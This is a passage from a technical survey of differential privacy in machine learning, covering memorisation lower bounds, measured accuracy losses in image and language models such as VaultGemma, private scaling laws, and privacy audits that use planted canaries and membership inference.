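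These figures can't be used to predict how much accuracy a real neural network will lose. The guarantee for noisy gradient descent requires a convex error function, and the lower bound describes the worst possible dataset. On real data, the useful part of the gradient may lie in far fewer than d directions. Bassily and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and Thakurta on certain generalised linear models, for which the extra error does not depend on d. An estimate based on the number of parameters can therefore greatly overstate the loss of accuracy.

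The formula can also be too optimistic because it leaves out computing time. The algorithm that achieves it takes n² steps, each using one record, which is 10²⁰ steps for ten billion records. By comparison, VaultGemma's training run computed about 5 × 10¹⁰ gradients.

### Why the best learner memorises rare examples

The convex bound concerns average error and does not show which examples accuracy drops for. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why it drops for rare ones. He treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of subpopulations, like different species photographed from different angles. A few are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. He focuses on problems where a learner cannot reliably predict a subpopulation's label before seeing an example of it.

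Suppose a dataset of n photographs contains a single picture of a puffin in flight. If such pictures make up about 1/n of all photographs, storing its label will help the learner classify future ones. If they are far rarer, storing it will barely help. One example is not enough to tell these cases apart, so the most accurate learner stores the label of every singleton (an example that is the only one from its subpopulation), including many that turn out to be useless.

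Feldman measures memorisation of a label by how much more likely the model is to predict it when the example is in the training data than when it is not. He then proves that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In his example, there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and each one the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to the error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that merely guesses on singletons gets a tenth of them right and has about 7 percentage points more error than the best learner, whose error is about 15%.

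Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation. Suppose that, given the rest of the data, no label for a singleton has a probability above p. A private model then predicts the true label with probability at most e^ε·p + δ, averaged over the possible labels. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 2, the limit is 74%, and the extra error in Feldman's example is at least 2 percentage points. With 1,000 equally likely labels and the same ε, the limit is below 1% and the extra error is almost 8 percentage points. The theorem applies even if the algorithm protects only the labels and releases only one prediction.

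Privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Feldman compares two groups, each with 5,000 subpopulations, under a limit on memorisation that corresponds to ε of about 1.8 with ten labels. The limit adds 1.5 percentage points of error for the group with 50,000 examples and 3.5 for the group with 10,000.

It is less certain how well this model describes real data. Feldman reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang later tested it on standard image datasets. Removing the memorised examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy, and they found many pairs of unusual training and test images in which classifying the test image correctly depended on the training image. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, states that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

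The loss of accuracy could also be larger or smaller than the theorem suggests. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features, so a model that couldn't memorise them would lose more accuracy. But if a developer can learn the rare labels from public data, the model doesn't need to memorise the private examples, and the loss shrinks.

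### Memorising details that do not matter

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, which take little space to store. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that accurate learning can require storing much of the information in the training examples themselves.

In one task, the learner must sort strings of d bits into clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at certain positions and sets the others by coin flips. From several strings in the same cluster, the learner can see which positions always agree. With only one string, it cannot tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so it must store a large share of both to recognise later members of the cluster.

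For tasks of this kind, Brown and colleagues show that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must satisfy

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd).

The left side is the mutual information between the training data X and the model M for an observer who already knows the distribution P that produced the data, so it measures only what the model reveals about this particular sample. The right side means at least a constant fraction of the nd bits in the data. In another task, which stands in for language modelling, the learner must predict the next symbol of a sequence. As the model's accuracy on this task approaches the optimum, it must contain almost all the information in a large subset of the training examples.

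Differential privacy rules this out. When the records are independent and δ is tiny, Brown and colleagues' limit is at most about six bits per record at ε = 2, however long the records are. A sequence of 1,024 tokens can contain thousands of bits. No differentially private learner can come close to the best accuracy on these tasks, even at values of ε too large to provide useful privacy.

The proof assumes that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption. The need to memorise shrinks as the learner sees more examples of each subpopulation. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) finds memorisation necessary in certain high-dimensional problems with only one relevant example.

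Information in a model is not always easy to extract, and the theorem does not provide a practical attack. But Brown and colleagues recovered singletons from simple neural networks trained on artificial data, using only the networks' answers.

### How often must a fact appear?

Group privacy limits how well a private language model can learn a rare fact. Suppose m training sequences contain the fact, and a model trained with those sequences blanked out would state it with probability p₀ when asked. A model trained with the sequences included would state it with probability at most e^{mε} times p₀, plus the amount that δ adds for a group of m sequences.

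A model that was not trained on a particular six-digit code would guess it with a probability of one in a million. At ε = 2 and VaultGemma's δ, training can raise that probability to at most about 7 in a million if one sequence contains the code, 0.3% if four do and 16% if six do. For seven sequences, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. The model can therefore have a one-in-two chance of guessing the code only if at least seven sequences contain it. The slack from δ is negligible, at about 0.00002 for seven sequences.

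If we ignore the slack, allowing a probability q takes at least ln(q/p₀)/ε sequences. At ε = 2, a ten-digit phone number would need 12 sequences for an even chance, while a fact that the model could already guess 1% of the time would need only two. The six-digit code would also need two at ε = 8.

Since VaultGemma's training data could repeat a document up to seven times, a single document could be enough for the limit to disappear.

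The bound permits a model to learn the code from seven sequences, but it does not show that any model does. A rough calculation with VaultGemma's settings suggests this would be difficult. Training used each sequence about four times, so seven sequences could push the parameters in a shared direction by at most 28 times the clipping limit C, before scaling by the learning rate. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in that direction adds up to about 194 times C, or seven times as much. Matching the noise would take about 48 sequences, even with perfectly aligned gradients. This calculation ignores changes in the learning rate and gradients during training, so only experiments can show how much factual knowledge a private model loses.

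### Language tasks where privacy is almost free

Some theoretical results from 2026 look much more encouraging. They come from a branch of learning theory in which a language is a set of strings. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and sees example strings. In identification, it must pick the candidate that best fits the source of the examples. In generation, it only has to output one new string that the source could have produced.

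*On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast the probability of failure in generation and the extra error in identification shrink as the number of random examples n grows. Without privacy, generation errors fall exponentially in n under certain assumptions about the languages, and identification errors fall almost as fast. Approximate differential privacy, the version with δ above 0, preserves both rates at any fixed ε as long as δ is not extremely small (1/n², for example, is large enough).

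Privacy reduces accuracy only slightly here because the correct answer usually leads by a wide margin. A string that makes up a share p of the source appears about np times in n records. An adversary would have to change about np records to hide it, while differential privacy only has to disguise a change to one.

Pure differential privacy, with δ = 0, can reduce accuracy more. Li and colleagues give a pair of languages for which generation errors still fall exponentially, but more slowly, at a rate proportional to ε when ε is small. Pure privacy also makes it hard to distinguish a string that never occurs from one that is very rare, because a single occurrence can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. If the learner does not know in advance how many strings it must check to rule out the wrong languages, pure privacy makes an exponential rate impossible for some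 collections of just two languages.

Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, give a purely private algorithm that, after enough examples, generates correctly for every countable collection of languages. But for some collections of k languages, a private generator needs a number of examples proportional to k/ε, while one is enough without privacy. Privacy can also make identification impossible when an adversary chooses the examples. In that setting, no purely private algorithm can identify the right language, even with unlimited examples, if the collection includes two languages that share infinitely many strings and differ by finitely many.

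These results are compatible with the need to memorise rare examples. Li and colleagues hold the source of the text fixed while n grows, and their constants depend on that source. Every string with a fixed probability eventually appears many times, so the tail of rare examples that causes the extra error in Feldman's analysis gradually disappears. In his example with 5,000 subpopulations, the extra error falls from 3.5 to 1.5 points as the data grow from 10,000 to 50,000 examples. A growing web corpus is different if it keeps adding new rare facts, because at any size it then contains some that appear only once or twice.

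The tasks also differ. A language model must answer questions about many particular things, whereas a generator in this theory only has to produce a single valid new string. It could succeed by producing only new sentences about the weather, without learning any rare facts.

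## Measured accuracy costs, from image classifiers to language models

Lower bounds describe the hardest datasets, so training experiments are needed to measure how much privacy reduces accuracy on ordinary ones. The ideal experiment would train the same network twice on the same data, once with DP-SGD and once without. Few published comparisons are this controlled. Researchers often also change the network, the amount of data or the starting point, any of which can hide or exaggerate the loss of accuracy due to privacy.

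### Image classifiers trained from scratch

For years, the usual test for private image classifiers was CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. In 2020, the best private neural network classified 66.2% of new images correctly, at ε = 7.53. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, did better with an older technique. They passed each image through a ScatterNet, a fixed set of filters that pick out features such as edges, and trained only a linear classifier on the results. The linear classifier scored 67.0% at ε = 3, and a small neural network in its place scored 69.3%. Without privacy, the linear classifier reached at most 71.1%, so privacy lowered its accuracy by about four percentage points.

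The filters use no privacy budget because they are not fitted to the data. The models built on them had more trainable parameters than the networks they beat, whereas a worst-case formula that grows with √d would suggest the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the result to how quickly a model can learn from the filters' features. Speed matters because private training must take small, noisy steps, and the privacy budget limits their number. Networks that learned their own features needed about ten times as much training data to overtake the filters.

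Better training methods then closed some of the gap. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with a standard 40-layer network, up from a previous best of 71.7%. They used very large batches and replaced batch normalisation because it breaks the privacy proof. They also made several altered copies of each image and averaged the copies' gradients before clipping. The averaged gradient still counts as one example's contribution, so the extra copies add computing time without weakening the privacy guarantee. But at ε below 3, their network did not beat the earlier results. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, credit Tang and colleagues with a later improvement from starting with a network trained on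 images generated by random processes.

Accuracy falls much further on harder tasks. ImageNet asks a model to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and De and colleagues reached only 32.4% accuracy on it when training from scratch at ε = 8. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022, since revised) gives 39.39% as the best later result at the same ε. The best non-private model trained only on ImageNet gets at least 86.7%, so even the better private model makes more than four times as many errors.

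The privacy figures in these experiments also somewhat understate the privacy loss. Developers try many learning rates and batch sizes on the private data and report the best run, and each trial leaks a little information. De and colleagues leave this leakage out of ε, as do Tramèr and Boneh, who doubt that anyone could count all of it, since even the range of settings worth trying comes from earlier work on the same images. Mokhtari and colleagues point out that switching to a tighter privacy accountant can also make a result look better although the training is identical.

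### Starting from a public model

Most of the accuracy loss disappears if developers first train a network normally on public images and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the private ones. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that De and colleagues measured with and without this pretraining. JFT-4B is a collection of about four billion images.

| Private data | Public pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
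|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 56.8 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet | none | – | – | – | 32.4 |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

They also fine-tuned the same JFT-4B network on ImageNet without privacy, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The non-private version scored 88.5%, so privacy lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points at ε = 8 and by only 4.7 points at ε = 0.5, where the guarantee is strong.

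*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* and *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (both 2021) extended the approach to text. The second reports results for four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on DART, a task that involves turning structured data into sentences. At ε = 6.8, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference sentences, rose from 38.5 for the smallest model to 43.8 for the largest, compared with 48.1 without privacy. Larger models did better under privacy even though DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains.

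### How much of that accuracy is borrowed

These results suggested that researchers had nearly solved private learning. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, and they raise three separate objections.

The main concern is the word "private", because a model that developers pretrain on web pages and then fine-tune with DP-SGD can still reproduce those pages. Someone may have put her phone number beside a research paper so that readers could ask about it, or someone else may have posted it without her knowledge. If the model gives out the number and she asks how a private model could do that, the developers can only answer that her data were not in the part they chose to protect. Tramèr and colleagues fear that such cases will make people distrust differential privacy elsewhere, for example in a census. Even datasets that researchers use every day contain sensitive material. Tramèr and Boneh's experiment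 took its extra training images from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures from the web that its creators withdrew on privacy grounds.

The second objection is that the benchmarks are too easy. All ten CIFAR-10 classes are also classes in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes, and private fine-tuning mainly has to adapt it to blurrier pictures. Hospital data, by contrast, may not resemble anything in the public set. Without any fine-tuning, BASIC-L, a large image model trained on web data, scored 59.6% on the medical image benchmark PCam. Its developers described this score as just above random guessing.

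The third is about who sees the data. Public pretraining works best with models too large to run on a phone, so people have to send their messages to a company's servers. Differential privacy then protects the training data from the model's users, but the company can see the messages those users send.

All three objections have reasonable replies. Developers can pretrain on carefully chosen text or on data whose owners have agreed to its use, although Tramèr and colleagues note that the benefit seems to come mostly from huge, unfiltered collections. Developers can also apply differential privacy from the first step of training, as Google did with VaultGemma. The third objection has weakened since 2022 because companies have developed much more capable small models, as the revised paper acknowledges in a footnote.

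Researchers can test the second objection. Mokhtari and colleagues, who include Tramèr and Kamath, propose medical benchmarks that use 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients and a training set of 35,126 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. They want separate rankings for models with no public data, with ImageNet, with one named web collection, and with any public data. They also ask for the score of the best public model trained without private images, because a private result below that score is pointless. A guarantee for single X-rays would give weaker protection to patients who have several.

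Two studies show how much a model learns from the private data itself. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then tested it on articles created after GPT-J's training data were collected. The automatic method FactScore split each generated article into single claims and counted the share that the real article supported. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a code-completion model with four billion parameters on the internal code of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. The last column of the table shows how much of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning remained with differential privacy.

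| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning | ε | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on new AI topics, % of claims supported | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 16 | 19% |
| The same | 32.9 | 37.7 | 31.6 | 8 | none |
| Articles on science, % of claims supported | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 16 | 38% |
| The same | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.5 | 8 | 35% |
| Code completion, overlap with real code | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 30 | 92% |
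| Code completion, rated by a language model | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 | 30 | 70% |

The results on the AI articles fit the objection well, since GPT-J's original training could not have covered most of these topics and private fine-tuning taught it little about them. The percentages are rough, because the gains are small and the gap between private and ordinary training on the AI articles at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. When the baseline is a version of GPT-J already trained to write Wikipedia articles on old topics, private training still keeps only 18% to 47% of the gain.

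Code completion kept far more of its gain, perhaps because programmers at one company share habits that appear in thousands of files. But the private model was trained on only 80,000 examples before it used up its privacy budget, while the ordinary one was trained on 8 million, so the private model's shortfall reflects both less data and more noise. Its ε of 30 also allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about ten trillion, which makes the formal guarantee vacuous. Grigorenko and colleagues rely instead on a membership inference test, in which the attacker's score fell from 0.901 to 0.606. That is still above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the private model leaked some information about its training data.

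### Scaling laws for private training

Pretraining with DP-SGD avoids the problem of unprotected web data, but it needs far more computation. Developers have to decide how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model, bigger batches and more steps. For ordinary language models, they use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the error of a large training run from the results of many small ones. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out scaling laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

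The main quantity is the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient. When the clipping limit is 1, it equals the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. The noise multiplier determines how private a step is, but the noise-batch ratio is a better guide to how well the model learns. A small noise multiplier doesn't help if the batch is so small that the noise still overwhelms the averaged gradient.

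Using the noise-batch ratio also reduced the computation the experiments needed. The team trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences, with either one of 18 noise levels or no noise. The team recorded the training error every 100 steps for up to 128,000 steps, then smoothed the results and interpolated between them to get a function for predicting error. If the error depends on the batch size only through the noise-batch ratio, the same runs can stand in for training with much larger batches. A privacy accountant calculates the ratio for any choice of ε, dataset, batch size and number of steps, and the fitted function gives the expected error.

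Bigger batches help only up to a point. Doubling the batch size doubles the chance that a step uses any given example, so keeping the same ε requires a larger noise multiplier. The increase is slight for small batches, and the noise-batch ratio falls by almost half, but for very large batches the multiplier nearly doubles too and the ratio barely improves. With a larger dataset or a larger ε, batches can grow further before the benefit fades, so McKenna and colleagues advise increasing data, computation and ε together.

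The amount of computation is roughly

6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps,

counted in basic arithmetic operations. With a fixed total, a larger batch has to come at the expense of something else, and the experiments show that it should mostly be the model. For 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while the best non-private one has about 10 billion. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens of text per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000. As ε grows, the best choice shifts slightly towards a larger model, smaller batches and more steps. But even at ε = 1,000, where the guarantee means almost nothing, the best ratio behaves more as it does at ε = 1 than as it does without noise.

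One comparison used three training plans, each with 10¹⁹ operations on data from 10 million people. The first plan had a model with 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295, close to what the ordinary scaling laws recommend. The second had 41 million parameters and batches of 15,879. The third had 4.5 million parameters and batches of 283,061, which an expert in private training might choose. Across the range of reasonable ε, a plan based on the new laws matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation. The saving was more than a hundredfold compared with the first plan.

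In private pretraining, extra computation eventually stops reducing the error. With 100 million people's data and ε = 1, the error reaches its minimum at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Models trained without privacy keep improving far beyond that. Larger models did better in the fine-tuning results because a pretrained model has gained most of its ability before it is trained on the private data. When pretraining is itself private, every additional parameter takes computation away from the batch.

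Searching for good settings adds to the burden of private training. Developers of non-private models can use maximal update parametrisation to find the best learning rate on a small network and apply it to a wide one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that this method fails with DP-SGD. Gradients are concentrated in a few directions but the noise is spread over all of them, so the noise makes up more of each update in wider layers. The paper's version of the method adjusts the noise and the clipping limits so that each layer has the same signal-to-noise ratio in the small network as in the large one.

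They used a GPT-2 model with 76 million parameters to tune one with 788 million, which cut the theoretical computation for each trial by 90%. The actual time fell from about 30 minutes to 11. The test was small, predicting Shakespeare character by character, and they mostly compared training error. Their ε of 2 also excludes the privacy loss from the search itself, which they calculate would add little. The method assumes that noise dominates the gradient, and Wang and colleagues say this no longer holds with batches as large as VaultGemma's.

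### What VaultGemma lost

Google used a refined version of the scaling laws to plan VaultGemma and predicted its final error to within 1%. By the formula above, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, on 2,048 of Google's TPU v6e chips. The model processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. As a crude estimate based on the 20-token rule, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters, compared with VaultGemma's one billion.

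*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
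| ARC-Easy | school science | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| SIQA | everyday social situations | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |

In its announcement of *VaultGemma*, Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That is fair as an average, but VaultGemma scores well below GPT-2 on HellaSwag and above it on TriviaQA.

The losses vary widely between benchmarks. On SIQA, which offers three answers per question, VaultGemma keeps about 80% of Gemma 3's advantage over random guessing. On TriviaQA, where guessing almost never works, it gets 28% as many questions right as Gemma 3. This is roughly what the theory of rare examples predicts, since the social common sense that SIQA tests appears all over the web, while the answer to a trivia question may appear in only a handful of places.

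The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may overstate the accuracy lost to differential privacy. VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of Gemma 2, so some of the gap may come from improvements in Gemma 3 that are unrelated to privacy. The comparison with GPT-2 understates the loss, because VaultGemma had newer data and methods that helped offset the noise.

### Privacy and false statements

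Ramesh and colleagues added Gemma 2 2B as a control, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters. They asked each model to write Wikipedia articles from their titles and measured the percentage of claims that the real articles supported.

| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
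| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Older random articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Both ordinary Gemma models beat VaultGemma on every set, by 5 to 11 points. One has a newer recipe and the other is larger, so neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy. That would require a one-billion-parameter model trained on the same data with the Gemma 2 recipe and no noise, which neither study includes. Still, privacy probably accounts for a good part of the gap. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included these articles and GPT-2's could not have.

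When these models haven't learned a fact, they make something up rather than say nothing. Researchers call this hallucination. In the fine-tuning experiment with GPT-J, private training spread the model's predictions over more possible next words. Raising a language model's "temperature", a setting that makes its choices more random, has a similar effect but keeps the words in the same order of probability. On topics new to GPT-J, private training also changed the order, so wrong words could become more likely than right ones. On topics GPT-J already knew from pretraining, the order stayed the same and private training did no measurable harm.

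Five graduate students checked a sample of the generated AI articles by hand. Among the better articles, they rated the average truth of the claims at 0.51 for ordinary training and 0.43 for private training at ε = 16. The share of claims supported by the source fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The sample was small and the students often disagreed with FactScore about which claims had support, but the ordinary model scored higher by both methods. On science topics, the private model often got more facts wrong despite having better perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

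Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must appear in the training data before a private model learns it. They invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y" and trained the smaller GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. A version that started from random parameters needed 30 appearances per pass even at ε = 1,311, and it learned none at any smaller ε.

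The guarantee itself allows more learning than this. At ε = 13, a single appearance of a fact may multiply the probability of an answer by more than 400,000, if the training method can make use of it. Here, the noise that DP-SGD needs to prove the guarantee prevents learning. These thresholds may not carry over to large models, because the invented facts came to only 580 statements per pass. VaultGemma's batches of half a million sequences make a repeated fact much easier to distinguish from the noise.

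### Do small groups lose more?

The same mechanism can affect groups of people as well as facts. If a batch of size B contains k members of a group, together they can shift the averaged gradient by at most kC/B, where C is the clipping limit. The noise in that direction has standard deviation σC/B regardless of k. If one group is a fifth the size of another, the most it can shift the gradient is therefore a fifth as much, against the same noise. Without privacy, developers can train for longer until the model learns the rarer cases, but under DP-SGD every extra step weakens the privacy guarantee.

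Experimenters have looked for this effect since at least 2019, when Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov published *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In 2020, Farrand and colleagues linked the question to imbalance in the training data. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, a 2023 paper by Berrada and colleagues, reported 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 1 after public pretraining.

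The two positions may be compatible. If a pretrained network already recognises the features of a small group, it has little left to learn about that group during fine-tuning, so the noise does less damage to accuracy. Fairness under privacy would then depend on who appears in the public data, and would be least reliable for groups that are also rare there, such as patients with an uncommon disease.

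## What attacks and audits find in privately trained models

Differentially private training puts a proven upper limit on how much a model can leak about any one record. The actual leak may be far smaller, because the proof allows for the worst possible dataset and an attacker who watches every training step. It may also be larger if the code has a mistake. To find out, researchers run privacy audits, in which they attack models whose training they control. If an attack succeeds more often than some value of ε allows, the true ε is higher, so the attack's success rate sets a lower limit on it.

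### How an attack sets a lower limit on ε

Suppose an auditor trains a model many times, sometimes with Jane Smith's record and sometimes without it, and an attacker guesses each time whether her record was there. He answers "yes" for 30% of the models that used it (true positives) and for 1% of the models that did not (false positives). His answer depends only on the model, so the privacy guarantee applies to it too. When δ = 0, a "yes" can be at most e^ε times as likely with her record as without it. Here it is 30 times as likely, so ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. If the developers claimed ε = 2, they were wrong. In general,

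ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

The auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of models. With 1,000 models of each kind, 300 true positives and 10 false positives, the true positive rate could be as low as 27% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8% at 95% confidence, which cuts the lower limit on ε from 3.4 to 2.7. Even an attacker who made no mistakes on these 2,000 models could not prove an ε above about 5.6, because zero false positives in 1,000 models is still consistent with a false positive rate of nearly 0.4%.

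An attack's accuracy is a poor guide to how large it proves ε must be. Suppose an attacker says "yes" for 80% of the models trained with Jane's record and 40% of those trained without it. At even odds he is right 70% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the first attacker. But his strongest evidence is a "no", which is three times as likely without her record as with it, so he proves only that ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, including rare ones, so a few very reliable guesses can prove a higher minimum for ε than many weak ones.

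The guarantee covers every possible record, so auditors can plant artificial records, called canaries, that are easy to detect. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, describe a typical canary for an image classifier, a picture with the wrong label. A model that never saw the picture will rarely give it that label, so a low error on it is a strong sign of memorisation. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, use a computer to adjust every pixel of the planted pictures. The strongest audits plant a gradient directly, for instance one that is zero in all but one entry, and look for its effect on that parameter in each noisy update. The proof covers such a gradient even though no real person could contribute it.

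According to Modi and colleagues, the best audits of DP-SGD come within about 30% of the proven ε, in some cases using only a planted picture and the finished model. Models with useful accuracy often have a proven ε near 8, and these audits make it unlikely that better accounting will show the true ε to be much smaller for the worst-case record. They don't show how much an ordinary record leaks.

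### Auditing in one training run

Training a large language model a thousand times for an audit is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) introduced a method that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the attacker scores the canaries, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

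If the training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to exceed any given count than if every guess were an independent coin toss with that probability of success. A count higher than such tosses could plausibly produce therefore rules out that ε. Using a separate coin flip to decide whether to include each canary avoids the uselessly weak result that treating the canaries as one group would give.

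A test of the method on CIFAR-10 used 5,000 planted gradients (canaries) and an attacker who saw every training step. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

| Proven ε | Lower limit from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

Much of this gap comes from the audit itself. Steinke and colleagues showed this in a simulation where they knew the true ε. They added Gaussian noise to 100,000 coin flips, which gives ε = 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. The attacker got 1,439 of 1,510 guesses right, or odds of about 20 to 1, which would suggest an ε of 3.0. After allowing for chance and for δ, the audit could prove only that ε was at least 2.675.

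The allowance for δ is surprisingly large. With only one run, the auditor cannot rule out a mechanism that usually behaves well but occasionally reveals many canaries at once. In the simulation, allowing for this multiplies δ by about 1,300, so δ could account for more than 1% of the guesses. DP-SGD almost certainly doesn't behave like that, but the method has to allow for it because it works for any algorithm. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also finds that the method is not tight for Gaussian noise, however carefully the auditor tunes it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gives up some of the generality. It proves that a canary's score under DP-SGD approaches a normal distribution, and uses that shape to learn more from a single run.

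Attackers who see only the finished model do worse than those with full access. For a proven ε of 4, *UniAud* (2025) cites earlier lower limits of about 1.3 for the first group and 2.2 for the second. Steinke and colleagues found that adding ordinary training images considerably weakened the attack on the finished model but made no difference when the attacker could see every step. Their two possible explanations are that hiding the intermediate steps protects people more than the proof can show, or that the attacks are weak.

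### Audits of language models

Much of the recent work on auditing language models has gone into designing better canaries. A string of random tokens is easy to tell apart from real text, but a model may not learn it well, especially in fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) instead generates canaries by sampling from a language model at a high temperature. These canaries are unusual enough to stand out but close enough to ordinary language for the audited model to learn.

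Their main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, which they fine-tuned without differential privacy on e-mails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They planted 3,000 canaries, usually ten times each, and held out another 3,000 for comparison. They measured leakage as μ instead of ε. An attacker with μ = 1.35 can tell planted canaries from held-out ones as well as someone can guess which of two bell curves a number was drawn from when their centres are 1.35 standard deviations apart. Such an attacker could identify 75% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the held-out ones.

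In Mitchell and colleagues' tests with private training, the new canaries revealed leaks in some cases where every older kind stayed below μ = 1.35, a level they treat as insignificant. An audit with only the older canaries would have missed these leaks. Staying below the threshold also doesn't guarantee strong privacy. The threshold's true-positive rate of 75% and false-positive rate of 25% prove only that ε is at least 1.1, but a mechanism whose whole behaviour matched μ = 1.35 would have an ε of about 6.2 at δ = 0.00001. Because μ is an estimate that assumes a bell-curve shape, it doesn't give a strict lower limit to compare with a proven ε.

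Some companies fine-tune a model on private text and release only the text it generates. To audit this practice, Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on 100,000 generated e-mails and attacked it. They learned less from it than from the original model, but they could still detect canaries planted in the private text and reconstruct the ends of some. They conclude that text is not safe to release just because a model generated it.

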